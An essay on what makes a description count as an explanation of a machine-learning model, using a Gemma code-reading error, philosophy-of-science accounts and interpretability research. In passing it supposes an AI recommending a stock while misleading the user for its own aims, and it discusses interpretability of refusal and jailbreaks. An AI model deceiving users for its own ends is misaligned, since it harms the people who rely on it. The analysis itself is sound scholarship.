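# What makes a description count as an explanation in machine learning

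## What can be explained about a model, and what explanation has meant

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a set of statements that answers a question about why the model does what it does. People mostly want one when the model has given a bad answer and they need to know whether it will do so again and what would stop it. Many accurate statements about a model, such as its size, its release date or a transcript of its answer, don't help with this. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what distinguishes an explanation from other true statements. Several of the tests that machine-learning researchers now run on explanations resemble positions in that argument, whether or not the researchers had it in mind.

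### The randomNum error

Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, makes a mistake small enough to follow in full. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found it with an automated search through mostly real user conversations. The prompt asks for an explanation of a 50-line script that animates rain, and the script contains this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
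  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In the call `randomNum(10, 2)`, `max` is 10 and `min` is 2. `Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Multiplying it by 10 gives a number from 0 to just under 10, and `Math.floor` rounds this down to a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gives the range as 2 to 9.

The name of the function's first parameter, `max`, is misleading because the parameter sets how many different values can come out, not the largest value. If the function had multiplied by `max - min`, which is 8, the results would have run from 2 to 9 and Gemma would have been right.

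Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses to the same prompt, and 26 contained the error. They then renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, changed nothing else, and drew 30 more, of which one contained the error. The renaming doesn't affect what the function returns. More surprisingly, Gemma's responses to the original prompt trace the steps correctly (multiply, round down, add) and then give a range that contradicts the trace.

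A deliberate change of this kind, which someone makes to see what else changes, is an intervention, and the altered prompt is a counterfactual version of the original. The investigation tried a number of others:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original (`max`, `min`) | 87% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original names, plus a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
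| Names `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| Original names, plus a request to find bugs | 43% |
| Names `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| Names `a`, `min` | 17% |
| Names `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| Names `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| Names `a`, `b` | 3% |

`max` and `min` do the damage together, and either alone does little. Other pairs do damage roughly to the degree that they suggest an upper and a lower bound.

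### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is why the same prompt can produce the error in 26 responses and not in the other four.

The computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, about 27 billion of them in this model, stay the same from one prompt to the next. They are set during training, when an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Further training then steers the model towards useful answers. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each input.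 Renaming `max` to `a` changes the activations but not the weights.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer. Karvonen and colleagues ran Gemma without one, so the correct tracing of the arithmetic is in the answer itself, a few words from the range that contradicts it.

### Several questions in one

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. The question "Why did Gemma get the range wrong?" contains several explananda.

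An explanation might concern one output, such as the ninth of the thirty responses. The same prompt with different random draws might have produced a correct response, so a complete explanation has to mention chance. An explanation that leaves chance out is about how often the error occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues set out to explain that frequency and how it shifts from prompt to prompt, which is a pattern of behaviour across inputs. Their explanation is that Gemma relies too heavily on the parameter names. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments on prompts can test, and they distinguish it from an account of the internal computation and from an account of the training data that produced the behaviour.

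Those also need explaining. Between the prompt and the words "2 to 9", the names must have affected the activations more than the correctly traced arithmetic did, and an engineer might want to know where in the network this happens and in what form. The experiment with `a` and `b` establishes that the names matter, but not what the network does with them.

A natural guess is that Gemma's training text included many functions whose parameters `min` and `max` really do mark the ends of the range, so the two names became a good enough clue to the answer. This may well be right, but editing the prompt could not confirm it. Someone would have to search the training data or retrain the model without such functions.

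The last explanandum is the part of the outside world that many models are built to predict, and it is easy to start explaining that instead of the model without noticing. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will be back within a month, and its predictions turn out to depend heavily on the patient's postcode. That dependence explains the predictions, but the weights can't be used to settle whether living in those postcodes makes people ill. In the Gemma case, it is hard to confuse an explanation of the model with an explanation of what it predicts. The reason `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11 is in the code, and nobody would offer it as the reason Gemma's answer was wrong.

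### Five philosophical accounts

Most philosophers of science who write about explanation are concerned with why things happen, and they set aside other uses of the word "explain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that people also explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why they made a decision, and that the last is often a justification. A model that defends "2 to 9" when a user asks about it is giving a justification of this kind. Philosophers with different theories of scientific explanation agree that a set of claims can be true and well supported without explaining anything, but they disagree about what has to be added.

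*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and its conclusion describes the event being explained. The opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving the mercury more room. The drop follows logically from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions: the conclusion must follow from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and the premises must be true. The same argument, made beforehand, would have predicted the drop, and they considered an explanation fully adequate only if it could have predicted the event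 in this way.

The randomNum error can in principle be strictly deduced, because the weights, the prompt and the random draws together determine every word of a response. However, the rules of a computer program are probably not general laws of the sort Hempel and Oppenheim had in mind. The claim about names gives only a probability. Hempel later allowed explanations whose premises make the outcome highly probable, and by this looser standard the 87% figure would explain a wrong response to the original prompt. It would not explain the four responses that did not contain the error, or the few wrong ones under the names `range` and `offset`, because those outcomes were improbable.

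Another question is whether a regularity about one model is a law. Hempel's example of a true generalisation that explains nothing was that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. He never found a criterion that satisfied him for distinguishing such accidents from laws.

The best-known counterexample is about a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the derivation explains the shadow's length. Rearranging the formula as *h* = *s* tan *θ* lets us derive the pole's 10-metre height from the shadow and the angle. This second derivation meets all four conditions, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

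If users sent Gemma the `max`/`min` and `a`/`b` versions equally often, an observer who saw only a response with the wrong range could infer that the names had been `max` and `min`, and would be right about 26 times in 27. But the wrong answer would not explain why the programmer chose those names.

Wesley Salmon took the flagpole example to show that causation was missing, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. In the theory he published in 1984, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led up to it. In the standard example of two billiard balls colliding, each ball's path is a process and the collision is an interaction. Salmon's test for a causal process is whether it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion made at one spot in a moving shadow does not travel on with the shadow.

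On this view, the comparison of 26 errors with 1 is evidence that a route exists from the names to the answer, and the explanation would be that route, namely which activations the names changed and how those changes reached the final words. The philosophers who applied Salmon's idea to biology say much the same about clinical trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomised trial, which can support the claim that a drug brings about recovery without revealing the drug's mechanism.

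In 1995, Christopher Hitchcock pointed out a weakness in tracing. A cue stick leaves chalk on the ball as well as giving it momentum. Only the momentum matters to where the balls end up, but the idea of a causal process doesn't distinguish it from the chalk. Networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Gemma processes all 50 lines of the script, so the code for the rain affects the activations too, and a complete trace of the computation would include it. Yet the error rate stayed about the same when the prompt contained only the function.

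On James Woodward's account, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An explanation has to let us answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Hooke's law for a spring, *F* = −*kX*, gives the force at the present extension *X* and also at half or twice that extension. The spring's colour has no place in the explanation because changing it would not change the force. If the spring is stretched too far, it breaks and the law no longer holds. The law can still explain the force at smaller extensions, because Woodward requires a generalisation to hold only under some range of interventions, and it need not be a law of nature. A wider range makes for a better explanation.

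Woodward could largely accept the claim about names, since the table of error rates answers a series of what-if questions. But by his criterion the explanation should also include the effect of asking for bugs, which the claim leaves out. The written report considers whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, and marks the idea as refuted because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. Even if that idea is wrong, the request cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. (The drop from 87% to 73% with the added comment is four responses in thirty and could be chance.) Karvonen and colleagues would probably not object, since they warn that many of the explanations their method produces miss important influences, and they do not treat the explanations as ground truth. All the edits in the table also concern one function, so it is unclear how widely the generalisation holds.

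Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher treated explanation as a property of whole bodies of knowledge. Roche and Sober's *Explanation = unification?* summarises Friedman's view as being that a law explains other laws when it reduces the number of laws that have to be accepted independently. For Kitcher, an explanation is better when fewer and stricter patterns of argument yield more conclusions. The standard example is Newton's theory, which covered both falling bodies and planets, where there had been two separate theories.

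A unificationist would ask what else the claim about names explains. It explains `upper` and `lower`, and it might be related to another of Gemma's errors. The model described the expression `*&a5`, left over from a program that turns compiled software back into source code, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, even when given the snippet alone. "The model follows a familiar association rather than what the code does" describes both. But Kitcher wanted strict patterns, and this one could fit almost any mistake until someone specifies which associations the model follows and when.

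Unification also has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the reverse, with the same premises and patterns. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, but people ordinarily regard only the first as explanatory.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that what counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which contains an often unstated contrast. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one is warped and not the one beside it, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The context also determines what kind of answer is relevant, such as a cause or a function.

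This works well on Gemma. The parameter names explain why it gave 2 to 9 and not 2 to 11. They do not alone explain why it gave 2 to 9 and not 2 to 10, which presumably has to do with programmers' habit of writing ranges that stop just short of their upper end. If we ask why the error turned up in this response and not in one of the four that escaped it, only the random draws differ. If another model gets the function right, the explanation for why Gemma does not lies in weights and training. Most of the disagreement over what would explain the error goes away once somebody states the contrast.

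Rival theorists can accept all of this, because so far the asker's interests have only determined what is to be explained. Van Fraassen went further and let context also decide which relation between answer and question counts as explanatory. Kitcher and Salmon objected that this allows any relation to count, so that the position of the stars could explain the time of someone's death. The obvious reply is that accepted science rules out such relations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true and still disagree about whether it explains. This is often the situation in research on language models. For example, two people can accept every figure in the table above and disagree about whether anyone has yet explained the error.

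## What separates an explanation from a description

A disagreement like that is hard to settle directly, so it helps to start with descriptions that almost everyone would refuse to call explanations and ask what they lack. Every statement in the four cases below is correct, so they must lack something other than truth.

### Four accurate descriptions

Suppose a user asks why Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and receives a printout of all 27 billion weights. Reading it at one weight per second would take about 850 years, and the printout would be the same for any other question about Gemma. Adding the activations for this prompt produces a trace, which is a record of every step of arithmetic between the prompt and the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output,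 and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. The trace contains the cause of the error, but the user has no way to tell which of the tens of billions of multiplications for every word mattered.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that when a model is linear and has few variables, a description of the whole prediction function can fully explain why someone got a certain prediction. If a lender's score is twice the applicant's income minus three times their debt, the complete list of weights has two entries, and it explains the score. A list of weights can therefore be an explanation, unless it is too complicated for anyone to follow.

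A lookup table that paired every possible prompt with the answers Gemma gives, and how often it gives them, would answer any of Woodward's what-if questions about prompts. To find out what renaming a parameter does, someone could look up the renamed prompt. The ten error rates that Karvonen and colleagues measured are in effect an extract from this table. The extract is informative because the researchers chose prompts that differ in one or two respects, so a reader can see the error appear and disappear as the names change. In the full table, those ten rows would sit among an astronomical number of others, with nothing to mark them as related. The table also would not show how the network gets from prompt to answer, and two networks that work quite differently could share the same table. Any table that someone could actually compile would cover only the prompts already tried.

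Compressing the table into a zip file makes it shorter without losing anything. The compression program finds strings that occur repeatedly, such as `Math.floor`, stores each once and refers back to it. These are regularities in how the text is spelled, but the user asked about a regularity in how Gemma treats parameter names. A cleverer program might find that one too, and then the file would contain an explanation in a form that nobody could read. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), suggests that a good explanation may need to be "locally decodable", meaning that a reader can take out one part and use it without unpacking the whole, which is generally not possible with a zip file.

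The remaining case is a good argument that the answer is correct. Working through the function's arithmetic explains why 2 to 11 is right. It doesn't explain why Gemma gave that answer in the four responses that avoided the error, because Gemma also traced the steps correctly in responses that ended with the wrong range.

Proving that an answer is correct doesn't show how the model reached it, even if the model never errs. If the function contained `max - min`, 2 to 9 would be correct and easy to prove, but Gemma might still have taken the range from the names. A user could accept this answer because of the proof, but the proof would give them no reason to trust Gemma's next answer.

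Sometimes an argument that an output is correct also explains why it was produced. "Because 7 × 8 is 56" is a reasonable answer to why a pocket calculator shows 56, since everyone knows that the display follows the arithmetic whichever numbers one enters. The explanation depends on that background fact, and the renaming experiment is evidence that the same isn't true of Gemma.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the related example of an AI that recommends a stock. Its past successes are a reason to believe the recommendation, but the user would rather hear about the company's business. They add that the AI might be misleading the user for its own aims, in which case even an excellent argument about the business might have little to do with why the AI recommended the stock.

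### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network is doing from its weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation in this field is valid if and only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network alone. The program that draws each word from the network's probabilities is part of a larger system, as are any search tools or additional prompts. An account of why the network gives "9" a high probability after "2 to" meets this criterion, but the remark that four responses avoided the error by chance does not, because the words are drawn outside the network.

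An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that really exist. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" is ontic, but "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" is not, because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a machine learning example from Varma and colleagues' work on why some networks suddenly switch from memorising to generalising. That work appeals to the "efficiency" of circuits, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as a hypothesised measure rather than a real entity in the network.

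A *causal-mechanistic* explanation must follow a continuous chain of causes up to the thing explained. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and their average spacing grows. "The rod expands because all metals expand when heated" does not qualify, although it cites the sort of general law that Hempel and Oppenheim required. The tungsten cube example also fails this requirement, because it does not connect the atoms to the weight step by step.

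An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their examples from the physicist David Deutsch. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is not falsifiable, because it is compatible with any weather. The Greek myth that the world turns cold each year while Demeter misses her daughter is falsifiable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. Australia is warm during the Greek winter, which refutes the myth, so an explanation can be falsifiable and still false. For Gemma, "the model got confused" is unfalsifiable because it fits any pattern of errors, whereas finding as many errors with `a` and `b` as with `max` and `min` would have counted against the claim about names.

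The definition excludes three of the four descriptions. The argument for correctness fails because it isn't about the network, and the lookup table and its zip file fail because they contain no causal chain. But the trace meets all four conditions, since it is about the network, refers to real numbers in it, follows the causal chain without a gap and could be checked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it is a valid explanation but say that it is not a good one, mainly because it is far too complex. This is reasonable, but it means that something other than the four conditions has to separate explanation from description.

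### Compression and understanding

One proposal is that compression separates an explanation from a description, an idea taken from the philosophy of understanding. Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers the rules and the general plan, and reconstructs the rest.

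The claim that Gemma relies on parameter names is a short description of this kind. A reader who knows a little about what programmers' words suggest can use it to roughly reconstruct the table of error rates and to guess the rates for names nobody has tried.

A zip file is also much shorter than the data, but Wilkenfeld excludes it because, he holds, understanding is a state of persons, and only compression that a person could use to reconstruct the information counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding, and that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Taken alone, these two statements are circular. Wilkenfeld's account avoids the circularity by describing understanding as an ability that one could test, but it makes what counts as an explanation depend on human memory and attention.

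An explanation may not always need to compress anything. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she learns why he is late, and the sentence seems to compress nothing. He replies that his account only ranks people by how much they understand. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can infer more from the same sentence and so understands more. That reply works for understanding, but the sentence about the meeting is still a good explanation that compresses nothing, and "this response escaped the error by luck" looks like another.

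### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also care about compression because of what makes it possible, which they call "structure". For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long list of a pendulum's positions over an hour. They reason that training data inherit structure from the world, and that a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of it. They conclude that the network already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. The idealised version, which they call the *ur-explanation*, consists of the network's computations over its learned representations. They define an explanation as faithful to the degree that it matches the ur-explanation.

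Jacqueline Harding proposes three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something. Suppose a researcher suspects that a pattern in Gemma stands for "this number is the upper limit". First, the pattern should be present when the prompt suggests an upper limit. Second, removing it should make the model worse at tasks that depend on upper limits. Third, adding it where it doesn't belong should make the model treat some other number as a limit. The third test checks that the pattern can misrepresent, which it must be able to do to count as a representation.

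Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that ur-explanations exist, and that each is unique, starts from a well-known defence of scientific realism. Scientific theories often predict things nobody had observed. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably about right, and the entities they describe probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. Networks predict new cases very well, so their representations probably correspond to something in the world. And if a researcher's account of a network correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests, the account is probably close to the ur-explanation. They then add, in a single sentence, that ur-explanations are unique.

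Uniqueness does not clearly follow from this argument. At most, the argument shows that an account which predicts well is close to the truth, and two accounts at different levels of detail can both be close to the truth, as with the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the right precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Appealing to a single underlying computation that people report at different resolutions would not help, because that computation is the trace, and they introduced the ur-explanation to get beyond the trace. Their companion paper opens with two explanations of the same network that contradict each other.

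The first application of the argument is also weaker than it looks. A network that relies on names such as `min` and `max` will probably predict well on most code even if it doesn't follow what the code does, so its success would not be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this when they say that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

### Two problems with the definition

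The finding about Gemma's parameter names isn't a valid explanation by these conditions, because the experiments on prompts didn't show what happens in the model between the names and the answer. Yet a programmer who hears about it knows to rename the parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't deny that such findings are useful. They say that "mechanistic" is not a term of praise, and they expect that reading a model's chain of thought, for example, could be valuable although it falls outside their definition. So "valid" here means valid as mechanistic interpretability, and it would be a mistake to use the definition to dismiss an explanation of behaviour.

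They argue that accounts based only on behaviour are risky when the stakes are high. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so such an account must leave some out or lump them together, and it may fail on unfamiliar ones. That seems right, but their own explanations have the same problem. They define faithfulness over a particular set of inputs, and a mechanism checked on ordinary code may not be the one the model uses on strange code.

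The ontic condition has a different problem, which is that we can't tell whether an explanation is valid without knowing whether the features it mentions are real, and that is often what is in dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no direct test. Many researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Using one means assuming that features are sparse and add up linearly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that some of these features may have little effect on what the model does, and they compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle without learning how any evolved.

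They again appeal to the no-miracles argument, which holds that if an explanation predicts well and survives interventions, its entities are probably real. But the causal and falsifiable conditions already require that evidence, so the ontic condition can't serve as a separate check. It is still a useful reminder that a feature's name may not refer to anything real.

### Several kinds of explanation

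Pluralists think that the search for one set of conditions is the mistake. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what each allows people to change, and holds that each needs its own standards:

| Kind | What it is for | A question about Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Finding the mechanisms behind a particular output | What in the network led to "2 to 9"? |
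| Expectation | Finding general regularities in the model's behaviour | When does it misread code? |
| Explication | Making an output understandable to a person | What does this user need to hear to follow it? |
| Role | Justifying the use of the model in its social setting | Should a programming course rely on it? |

Yao's analogy is a doctor who writes a wrong prescription. The doctor's training shows that they were allowed to prescribe, but not whether they misjudged the case or the diagnostic equipment was faulty. Similarly, a regulator's approval may justify a hospital in using a model, but it doesn't explain to a patient why the model produced a certain result.

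On this view, what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a valid explanation is only part of what is needed. Yao prefers to call the methods that expose mechanisms "AI model diagnostics" and compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators need the recording, but the cause of a crash may be maintenance, the crew or the rules they were following. Yao doesn't think the four kinds are independent, however, because an account that a user finds clear still has to match the mechanisms that produced the output.

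Using one word for all four is somewhat risky, because a company could give a justification to someone who asked for a cause and claim to have explained itself. Yao's separate names are meant to prevent this, but they work only if people say which kind they are asking for.

Räz is a pluralist too, but he classifies explanations by both what they explain and what they use to explain it. His classification shows that people affected by a model's decisions can have a use for its internals, contrary to a common assumption. An applicant rejected by a bank may care only about the decision, but the best explanation of that decision may draw on the model's structure or training. Another applicant may only need to know which input the model received. If the bank entered the wrong income, that fact explains a good deal without a mechanism or a general rule.

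Räz thinks explanations have to be grounded in facts, at least to some extent, and that people have to be able to grasp them, if necessary after scientific training. These requirements are in tension, since making a complicated model graspable usually means leaving things out or distorting them. He hopes there is a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but says nobody has identified them yet.

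## Whether an explanation must be causal

Many researchers would reject any explanation that doesn't identify a cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an unbroken causal chain. A weaker requirement is that an explanation name something that makes a difference to the behaviour, which the finding about Gemma's parameter names would meet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is, among other things, "testable by interventions". By that definition, a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output, is a useful clue but not a mechanistic explanation. This definition is only one proposal, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who look for mechanisms don't yet share a formal definition of what they are looking for.

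### The argument from dependence

The argument for requiring causes has three premises:

1. Someone who asks why a model behaved as it did wants to know what the behaviour depends on, since that is what they would have to change to get different behaviour.
2. A correlation between some property and the behaviour doesn't show dependence, because something else may be responsible for both.
3. An intervention does show dependence, if it changes the property and nothing else that matters, and the behaviour changes too.

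If these accounts are right, an explanation makes a causal claim, and whoever offers it needs to support it with an experiment or equally good knowledge of the program.

Suppose that in a spam filter's data every message with the word "prize" also has an exclamation mark, and no other message has either. The filter flags exactly the messages that have both. Three different filters would do this:

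| The message contains | Filter that uses only the word | Filter that uses only the mark | Filter that uses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| Neither | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| The word only | Flags it | Passes it | Flags it |
| The mark only | Passes it | Flags it | Flags it |

Only the first two rows occur in the data, and the filters agree on both, so collecting more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. If the real filter uses only the word, deleting the exclamation mark from a flagged message leaves it flagged, and adding one to an innocent message does not get it flagged. "The filter flags messages with exclamation marks" is still accurate for every message in the data, but a sender who relied on it and removed the mark would still have the message flagged.

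Woodward's account leads to the same conclusion. To explain a model's output, a rule must match the output on the actual input and on at least one altered input where the output is different. The rule about the word meets this requirement. The rule about the mark does not, because it is right about the original message but wrong when someone changes only the mark.

The account requires a rule as well as a contrast. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that £3,000 more in income would have got them the loan, the applicant will probably infer that income has to pass some threshold. That inference makes the statement feel explanatory, but it may be wrong if the model is complicated. A saliency map also lacks a rule, because it marks the pixels that matter without showing how they matter.

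A causal explanation of a model's output cites the causes of that output, which can run in the opposite direction from causes in the world. If a model calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the shadow's length explains the model's answer but not the pole's actual height.

### Three levels of causal claim

Some causal claims are much easier to support than others. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models using a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal.

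| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read off from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change whether the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold up against new jailbreaks |
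| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

At the level of association, a researcher might collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict refusal from the activations. Even if the probe is perfectly accurate, those activations might not cause the refusal. An earlier layer could detect something else, such as violent vocabulary, and affect the activations and the refusal by separate routes.

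To reach the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations and lets the rest of the network run, usually averaging the result over many prompts. A change could have a large effect on some prompts and none on others, so the average doesn't determine what would have happened with any particular prompt.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In medicine, a patient who took a drug can't also have gone without it. With a network, however, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws and change one activation. The researcher must still decide what to hold fixed, for example whether later components should respond to the change or stay as they were. The open questions that Joshi and colleagues list include when such a rerun gives the true counterfactual answer.

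Joshi and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers describe results from one level in the language of a higher one. For example, researchers often check a feature's label, such as "requests for weapons", by testing whether it predicts when the feature is active on new text. A successful test shows that the label and the feature's activity are correlated, but not that the feature affects the model's output. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which scores of this kind were high even for random structure.

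Claims about circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a behaviour, usually have better support. Researchers disable the circuit and see the behaviour change, or insert activations into it and produce the behaviour. But inserting activations shows only that the circuit is one way to produce the behaviour. Calling it "the circuit for refusal" implies that the model needs this circuit to refuse and has no other that can do it, and those claims require further tests.

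To find out how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and compared the level of each method with the level that the claim's wording suggested. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially counterfactual but many researchers may use more loosely. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings. This seems fair, although a reader who takes the wording at face value will still be misled.

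### Models as mathematical objects

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that explanations of machine learning models aren't causal. He holds that a trained model is a mathematical object that maps inputs to outputs, and that mathematical objects don't cause anything. For example, 7 doesn't cause 49, even though squaring 7 gives 49. The electrical charges in a computer chip have causes and effects, but the same model could run on a different chip, and people who want to know why it turned down a loan aren't asking about the chip.

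Buijsman still sees a use for interventions, because the output depends on the input and the function that the model learned depends on the training data. He argues that changes to a model meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention once the word "cause" is removed from them. For example, a change to the input can affect the output only through the model. One of his cases is face recognition systems that were much less accurate on darker skin. The training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. Making the data more representative significantly reduced the gap in accuracy, and engineers would run that experiment in the same way whether or not they considered the dependence causal.

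The harder problem for Buijsman is direction, because mathematical dependence can run both ways. Some programs already calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. So "if the model had approved the loan, the income would have been £3,000 higher" may be as true as the reverse, yet nobody thinks the approval explains the income. Buijsman gets the direction from the order of execution. A computer running the model has the input before it calculates the output, and changing the output by hand does not change the input.

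That is a sensible answer, but it takes the direction of explanation from the causal order of events in a machine, so it still relies on causation. It also matters what is being explained. Gemma's 26 wrong answers were events on particular computers, and if a faulty memory chip had garbled one of them, the mathematical function would not explain it.

His examples of "explanation by constraint" are a bigger threat to the causal requirement. One is a theorem about fairness, which says that three common measures can't all be equal between two groups except in special cases. Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men carry a disease, and a test detects 90% of carriers and clears 90% of non-carriers in both groups. The test flags 26% of women (18% who are carriers and 8% who are false alarms) but only 18% of men (9% and 9%). In general, the share of a group that the test flags is

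*f* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

where *p* is the share of carriers in the group, *t* the share of carriers the test detects and *s* the share of non-carriers it clears. If *t* and *s* are the same for both groups, *f* can be the same only if *p* is too, or if *t* + *s* = 1. In the second case the test flags carriers and non-carriers equally often and is useless.

This explains why engineers who equalise two of the measures keep finding a gap in the third, and it does so without mentioning anything inside a model. No change to the weights would equalise all three. So the causal requirement is too strong as a rule about every explanation in machine learning. It is much more plausible for questions about why a particular model does one thing rather than another, which are most of the questions people ask.

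### Causes with a backup

Even for those questions, the usual experiments can miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks hit it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither caused it to break.

The spam filter that uses either cue is an example. If a message contains both, deleting just the word or just the mark doesn't change the filter's output. A researcher who tried only these two deletions would conclude that the filter ignores both cues.

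A related pattern occurs in language models. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, act as backups that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. Disabling a backup while the main heads still work has no visible effect. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks pattern, with both causes fully active at once, in a large language model. When several components contribute to an output, each usually adds a little, so removing one measurably changes the output.

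The filter's output does depend on the exclamation mark when the word is absent, and the right intervention will reveal this, so none of this counts against looking for causes. Mueller recommends switching components on when they are inactive as well as disabling them when they are active. For the filter, switching on means adding an exclamation mark to an innocent message, which the filter then flags.

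Backups in networks are harder to find because researchers may have to disable several components together and don't know which. A network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ possible sets of components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this problem among the limits of mechanistic analysis, noting that researchers struggle to tell whether a computation they have found is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. 'No change' after disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part.

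Chains of causes are also a problem. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one component of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first making any difference to the output.

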